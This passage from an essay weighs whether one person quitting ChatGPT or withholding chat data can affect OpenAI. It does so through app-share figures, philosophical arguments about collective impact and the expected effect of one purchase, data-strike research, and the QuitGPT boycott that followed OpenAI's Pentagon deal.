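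Model quality and user numbers are hard to separate here, because one led to the other. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3 had helped Gemini to grow, and its monthly users rose from 650 million to 750 million in a quarter. A competitor's better model would have worried OpenAI even if nobody had switched to it, but it would have been much less urgent. Altman's emphasis on core products suggests that he was worried about losing customers.

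An alarm of this kind doesn't necessarily speed up progress towards more capable models. A company that moves engineers onto making its chatbot faster and more pleasant may have fewer people left for ambitious research, but it may also release its next model sooner. It's unclear from Nolan's account which of these happened at OpenAI.

### Losing share while gaining users

By early 2026, ChatGPT's lead among people who use AI apps had narrowed considerably. The figures below are from the app tracker Apptopia, as reported by Nolan.

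| App | Share in January 2025 | Share in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% |

ChatGPT's market share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year when its weekly users more than doubled, because the whole market grew even faster. If ChatGPT's audience grew 2.25 times, the market must have grown about 3.4 times. This is approximate because Apptopia tracks apps, while OpenAI also counts people who use the website.

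Nolan suggested in February that a continued decline could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public, especially if Anthropic did so first. Anthropic has since gone public, and OpenAI, which reportedly meant to list its shares in 2026, has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027. The delay is consistent with his prediction, though recent reports attribute it to revenue, cash and the valuation, and don't mention app share. Claude had fewer app users than its main competitors, but Anthropic was stronger among businesses, with about a third of that market against 25% for OpenAI, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor.

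Users who opt out of training still count in the market-share figures, because Apptopia and Similarweb, which estimates website visits, don't need the text of conversations.

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini lowers OpenAI's user count and raises Google's. The alarm of December 2025 suggests that OpenAI responds to such losses by competing harder, so if enough people switch, the race could speed up even as OpenAI becomes weaker. People who stop using chatbots altogether also lower OpenAI's count, but they don't give a rival more users for OpenAI to win back.

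## Whether one person's use can matter, and what groups can do

Investors would notice if 200 million people stopped using ChatGPT, but not if one person did. Philosophers disagree about whether it follows that one person has no reason to stop. They have mostly debated this kind of question using the example of one person buying chicken.

### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most people who buy a chicken change nothing, because the butcher would have ordered the same number of crates without them. A shopper makes a difference only if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, because one fewer purchase would then have meant one fewer crate.

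A shopper who has no idea how many other people will buy a chicken should put the chance of this at 1 in 25. The expected effect is that chance multiplied by the size of the effect:

(1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of a purchase. If the butcher ordered 1,000 chickens at a time instead of 25, the chance of triggering an order would be 40 times smaller and the effect 40 times larger. Kagan concludes that shoppers should treat each purchase as if it made one more chicken suffer, even though it probably makes no difference.

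He allows one exception. If a reliable caller tells you that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, you know that yours will be the 67th and that buying it will change nothing.

Kagan argues that even harms that seem to build up too smoothly to have a tipping point must have one. Suppose a thousand people each flip a switch that increases the current through a torture victim by too little for the victim to feel. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when all are on, so the report must change at some switch, which makes the case impossible as described. A chatbot that seems to improve imperceptibly with each training chat would likewise have points at which somebody notices.

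### Buffers

Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people usually know more than this argument assumes. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month.

One purchase from Richard has an expected effect of practically zero, because his sales records show that he won't sell exactly 18,001 shirts this month. The butcher's arithmetic would instead give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts. The effect depends mostly on how far current sales are from the tipping point, and the spare shirts act as a buffer between the two. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have buffers at every stage. He makes the same point about electricity, arguing that a power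 station doesn't burn less fuel when somebody switches off a lamp.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt example but deny that the chicken industry resembles it. They cite an estimate that when demand falls on a large scale, farms raise about 0.76 fewer chickens for each chicken that people stop buying. Americans eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens a year, and no shopper knows the total to the nearest million. The industry may have large buffers, but the shopper can't tell whether sales are in the middle of one or at its edge. Under fairly cautious assumptions about that uncertainty, Isaacs and his colleagues calculate that one purchase leads to at least 0.68 extra chickens on average.

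They also point out that buffers weaken a large group's signal as well as one person's. If only one message in ten gets from the shop to the farm, a million purchases lose nine-tenths of their expected effect, just as a single purchase does. Someone who believes that a mass boycott would work therefore needs a special reason to think that one boycotter contributes much less than an equal share. This reply is convincing for chickens, but whether it works for ChatGPT depends on what a user can know about the total.

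### One user and the next hundred million

OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users on 27 February 2026 and 1.2 billion on 29 September. On 31 July it announced more than a billion active users, but CTV News noted that this figure covers all of OpenAI's products.

Suppose OpenAI always rounds down to the nearest 100 million, and investors see only the rounded figure. One person then matters only if the true total is exactly on a step. To somebody who knows nothing about where the total falls between two steps, the chance of that is 1 in 100 million:

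(1/100,000,000) × 100,000,000 users = 1 user

Rounding alone therefore doesn't defeat Kagan's argument. If reaching a new step let OpenAI raise an extra $1 billion (an invented figure), one user's expected contribution would be $10.

The answer changes when the user has a rough idea of the total. In the table below, "give or take" means one standard deviation, so the true total has about a two-thirds chance of being within that distance of the estimate.

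| What the user knows about the total | Chance of tipping a step | Expected change in the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1 in 100 million | 1 user |
| 1.25 billion, give or take 50 million | about 1 in 101 million | 0.99 users |
| 1.25 billion, give or take 10 million | about 1 in 3.4 trillion | 0.00003 users |
| 1.3 billion, give or take 10 million | about 1 in 25 million | 4 users |

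A user who has a good estimate of the total number of users, and whose estimate falls midway between two steps, is in the position of Richard's customers. If the estimate is vague, the user's expected effect is almost exactly one user, as Isaacs and colleagues would predict. A user who knows that the total is very close to a step has a larger expected effect than average.

Most outsiders have only a rough idea of how many people use ChatGPT. In early December, OpenAI was still giving the figure as over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Between February and September, ChatGPT gained an average of about 1.4 million users a day. At that pace, it would have added another 90 million by December and be close to 1.3 billion. If growth had stopped, it would still be near 1.2 billion. The published figure fits both cases. Similarly, OpenAI gave "more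 than 900 million" both in February and about a month later.

So the chance that one user triggers a step is about what Kagan would expect. The assumption that triggering one has a large effect is weaker. If OpenAI announces each milestone as soon as it reaches it, one missing user only delays the announcement. At 1.4 million new users a day, or 16 a second, the delay is about 0.06 seconds, and no investor will pay less because of that.

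Investors also compare user numbers with forecasts. OpenAI reached its target of a billion weekly users about seven months late, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It was roughly 100 million users short at the deadline, the end of 2025, so one more user, or even a million more, would not have been enough to meet the target.

The count is also imprecise. OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person can be counted more than once because of multiple accounts, devices and cookies, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Someone who leaves might therefore reduce the count by two or three. But investors who know the figure is rough have good reason to ignore small changes in it.

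A tiny chance can matter if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that if 100 million people gave up chatbots, the risk of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people on Earth would fall by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 for each person who quit. This is equivalent to each person having a 1 in 125 chance of saving a life, which would be an excellent reason to give up a free chatbot.

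But the 0.01 is invented, and the true figure could be zero or even negative. If OpenAI reacts to losing users by competing harder, as it seems to have done in December 2025, people who leave could speed up the race. Leaving also saves the company computing power. Kagan and his critics agree that if buying fewer chickens has any effect, it is good for chickens. Free users can't be as sure that leaving will help, and multiplying by enormous stakes magnifies that uncertainty.

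### One conversation in a training set

The same method works for training data. In the earlier example, 100 million chats raised a model's score by 5 points, and the last chat added only 14% as much as the average one, or 0.000000007 points. Suppose the lab releases a new model only when its score reaches the next tenth of a point. The chance that the last chat tips it over is:

0.000000007 / 0.1 = 0.00000007, or about 1 in 14 million

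Multiplying that by the tenth of a point at stake again gives an expected effect of 0.000000007 points, so the threshold doesn't change the answer. This figure is the chat's marginal contribution, which is much smaller than the average contribution because extra data brings diminishing returns. For the butcher, the marginal and average contributions are the same, because the hundredth chicken sold counts as much as the first.

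A rare expert can be much closer to a tipping point. Suppose a lab writes a new test whenever five people report the same mistake. In one small field, only ten specialists could spot a certain mistake, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. A specialist's report is decisive if exactly four of the other nine also report it:

126 / 512 ≈ 25%

Nine people can each report or not report in 512 ways, and in 126 of those exactly four people report. Suppose instead that 100,000 people come across a common mistake about rent and 1% report it. The lab gets about 1,000 reports when it needed five, so one more makes no difference. The Glasgow tenant's correction probably makes no difference either, unless few people ask about Scottish law.

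These numbers are also invented, and a lab might fix a serious mistake after a single report. That would make the expert's report even more valuable, provided nobody else had already reported the mistake.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, thinks the whole dispute rests on the mistaken assumption that an act can help to bring something about only if it might make a difference. Many people vote to help their candidate win without imagining that the election will come down to their ballot. Nefsky thinks they are right to see their vote as real progress towards the result.

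*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only one extra drop, too little for him to feel, yet pouring it in seems to help.

Some contributions are useless, though. Suppose a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Two passers-by put in $5 and $10 to feed some starving hikers, which buys three bars. A third person could add a quarter, but the hikers would still get three bars. Nefsky sees no moral reason to add it. She objects in a similar way to Kutz's view that people are responsible for joint projects they mean to take part in. She finds it hard to see how you could do your part in a project by doing something useless to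 it.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the conditions under which an act can help, on Nefsky's account. Applied to someone who quits ChatGPT in the hope that OpenAI will raise less money, they are:

1. It is possible that OpenAI will raise all the money it wants, at least partly because too few people quit.
2. It is possible that OpenAI will fall short, at least partly because enough people quit.

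Both are possible while OpenAI's funding round is still open, although reports attribute its difficulties to other causes. On this view, quitting can help to change the result only until the round closes.

The conditions require only that both results are possible, however unlikely. They are therefore easy to meet, but the resulting reason to quit may be very weak. Nefsky objects to Kagan's approach partly because it can produce reasons so slight that a little convenience outweighs them. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account fails by the same standard. This is a serious problem in applying her account to free users, who would be giving up something useful and need to know how much good that would do.

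Nefsky suggests that our duty in such cases is to act often enough over time, not on every occasion. Someone worried about the climate should avoid driving and flying often enough, but needn't feel guilty about any one trip. This works fairly well for training data, since a person who shares half as many chats gives the lab less data. It works badly for user numbers, because someone who cuts down from fifty chats a week to one still counts as a weekly user.

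### What a group can withhold

A group can also be too small to matter. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's sacrifice is futile often apply equally to the whole group of people willing to join in. If 2.5 million people left ChatGPT together without knowing how far the actual total was above the last step, they would have a 1 in 40 chance of lowering OpenAI's published total by a step. If they knew the actual total was 50 million above the last step, they would know that leaving could not lower the published one.

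Groups can improve their chances by choosing which data to withhold and whom to recruit. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent and two co-authors published simulations of data strikes against recommender systems, which predict what people will like from other people's ratings. Drawing on that work, Vincent and colleagues suggest that strikers could target one kind of film, making recommendations for those films worse without affecting others. They also suggest recruiting heavy users, who influence such systems more than most users do.

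Without that kind of targeting, a strike has to be very large. The curve used earlier to illustrate data strikes (performance = share^0.14) gives these results:

| Share of users on strike | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| 0.28% (2.5 million out of 900 million) | 0.04% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |

People can have much more effect by giving their data to a small competitor, since data from a fifth of users can bring most of the possible improvement to its product, as noted earlier.

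Neither result applies directly to chatbots. A film recommender learns mostly from its users' ratings, whereas a language model also learns from books, websites, paid reviewers and automatically graded exercises. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test, and users' chats account for 5 of those points. If half the users went on strike and the curve applied to those 5 points, the model would lose less than half a point. The lab could also keep using the model it had already trained, or pay people to write replacements for the missing chats.

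Recent experiments on language models are more encouraging for people who want to help a small developer. A few thousand volunteers could supply the 14,000 or so conversations that improved Kleine Buening and colleagues' small models. The results described earlier suggest that these conversations should include plenty of complaints, and that many volunteers giving a little each would help more than a few giving a lot. None of these experiments tested how much worse a leading model becomes when a share of users is removed from its training data, so they don't show how much a strike would hurt OpenAI.

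Getting people to join may be easier than getting them to follow through. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's technology in protest, and 30% said they were already doing so. But they also cite a study of people who had left the dating app Grindr, most of whom deleted the app from their phones without trying to close their accounts or have their data erased.

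### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026 and urged people to cancel their subscriptions and stop using ChatGPT. It targeted OpenAI rather than AI in general. Bregman argued that it could succeed because it had a clear target and people had good alternatives, as in the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023.

The campaign grew quickly after a dispute over military uses of AI. Anthropic had asked the US Department of Defense to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, around the weekend of 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). On 3 March, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San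 Francisco.

The campaign claimed more than 2.5 million participants by early March, up from 1.5 million earlier. According to FOX 4 News, that total included people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or shared news of their boycott on social media. It could therefore include people who posted about the boycott but kept using ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been only 0.28% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

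*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon deal, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a single day.

A 295% jump means that nearly four times as many people as usual deleted the app, but Alberto doesn't give the usual number. If 100,000 people usually deleted it each day, the jump added 295,000. At its average growth rate between February and September, ChatGPT would gain that many users in about five hours. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, remove old chats or stop anyone from using the website.

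Alberto calculates that if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. That is $120 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $30 billion in annual revenue it was aiming for at the time. He also considers a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, who had groups of 20 people agree on a convention and then planted a minority to push for a different one. Nothing changed until the minority reached 25%, when the whole group switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in February was 225 million people. Alberto acknowledges that the comparison is loose. It probably overstates how many people would have to leave, because Centola's participants had to agree with one another, while people can use different chatbots.

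ChatGPT kept growing, gaining about 300 million weekly users between February and September. That rules out a collapse, but the boycott may still have slowed its growth. The missed target of a billion users isn't evidence that it did, because the deadline had passed before the campaign began.

ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott. Its share of daily chatbot users in the United States fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Alberto. He reports that Claude's share tripled in February and implies that the Pentagon dispute was the reason. But OpenAI announced its deal at the end of the month, so the deal itself can't explain much of that rise.

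Claude went from outside the top 100 to first place in Apple's US App Store, and its downloads quadrupled in ten days, which is the clearest sign that the dispute changed what people did. Many of the people who turned against OpenAI evidently went to another frontier lab rather than giving up AI. Some may have kept ChatGPT as well, since by then one chatbot user in five had more than one chatbot app. Nobody has published a count of those who stopped using chatbots altogether.

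Switching from ChatGPT to Claude is a success for someone who objects to OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, but it may achieve nothing for someone who wants the AI race to slow down. It may even make the race worse by strengthening one competitor and alarming another. A boycott meant to slow the race would have to ask people to give up Claude and Gemini too, so it would lose the good alternatives that made QuitGPT so easy to join.
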